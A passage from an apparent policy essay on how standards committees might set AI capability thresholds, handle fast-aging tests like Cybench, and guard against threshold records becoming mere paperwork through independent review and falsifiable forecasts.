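A standards committee can separate the parts of a standard that change slowly from those that change quickly. Definitions and the items in a threshold record should last for years. Suitable tests and the scores that matter could go in a separate list that a technical body updates every few months. That body would need its own experts and access to the newest models, so this would cost more than an ordinary standard.

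A standard can also lock in an immature method. If a committee had required Cybench, the set of hacking exercises, in 2024, developers would now be running a test on which the best models get nearly perfect scores. Ziosi and colleagues raise a similar doubt about *safety cases*, structured arguments that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Engineers developed them for mature technologies, and they are less useful when the risks are numerous, poorly defined or hard to model.

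A standards committee could set strict requirements where the practice is clear, such as a dated baseline and a stated margin. Where researchers still disagree, it could require developers to publish the evidence for their chosen test, and give that part of the standard an expiry date. The usual approach is to specify what a developer must show and leave the choice of method open. But existing standards are already often too abstract, according to the Oxford comparison, and a requirement to use "appropriate tests" would hardly constrain anyone.

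The hardest objection to answer is that the record could become mere paperwork. A company could complete every line of the sample record and still choose estimates that put the threshold well above its next model's capabilities. An auditor who only checks that each line has an entry would approve it. Completing the record could also take safety staff away from testing, and executives may take more reassurance from a thick file than they should.

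Two protections are an independent reviewer who repeats the derivation and a forecast that can turn out wrong. In the hospital example, if the model scored 25% and the estimates were right, the chance of 30 or more successful attacks in a year would be about 0.1%, assuming that attacks were independent. A year with 30 successful attacks would therefore give the regulator grounds to make the developer redo its estimates, however complete the paperwork was. It would not prove that the model was responsible, since criminals might have found a new software flaw.
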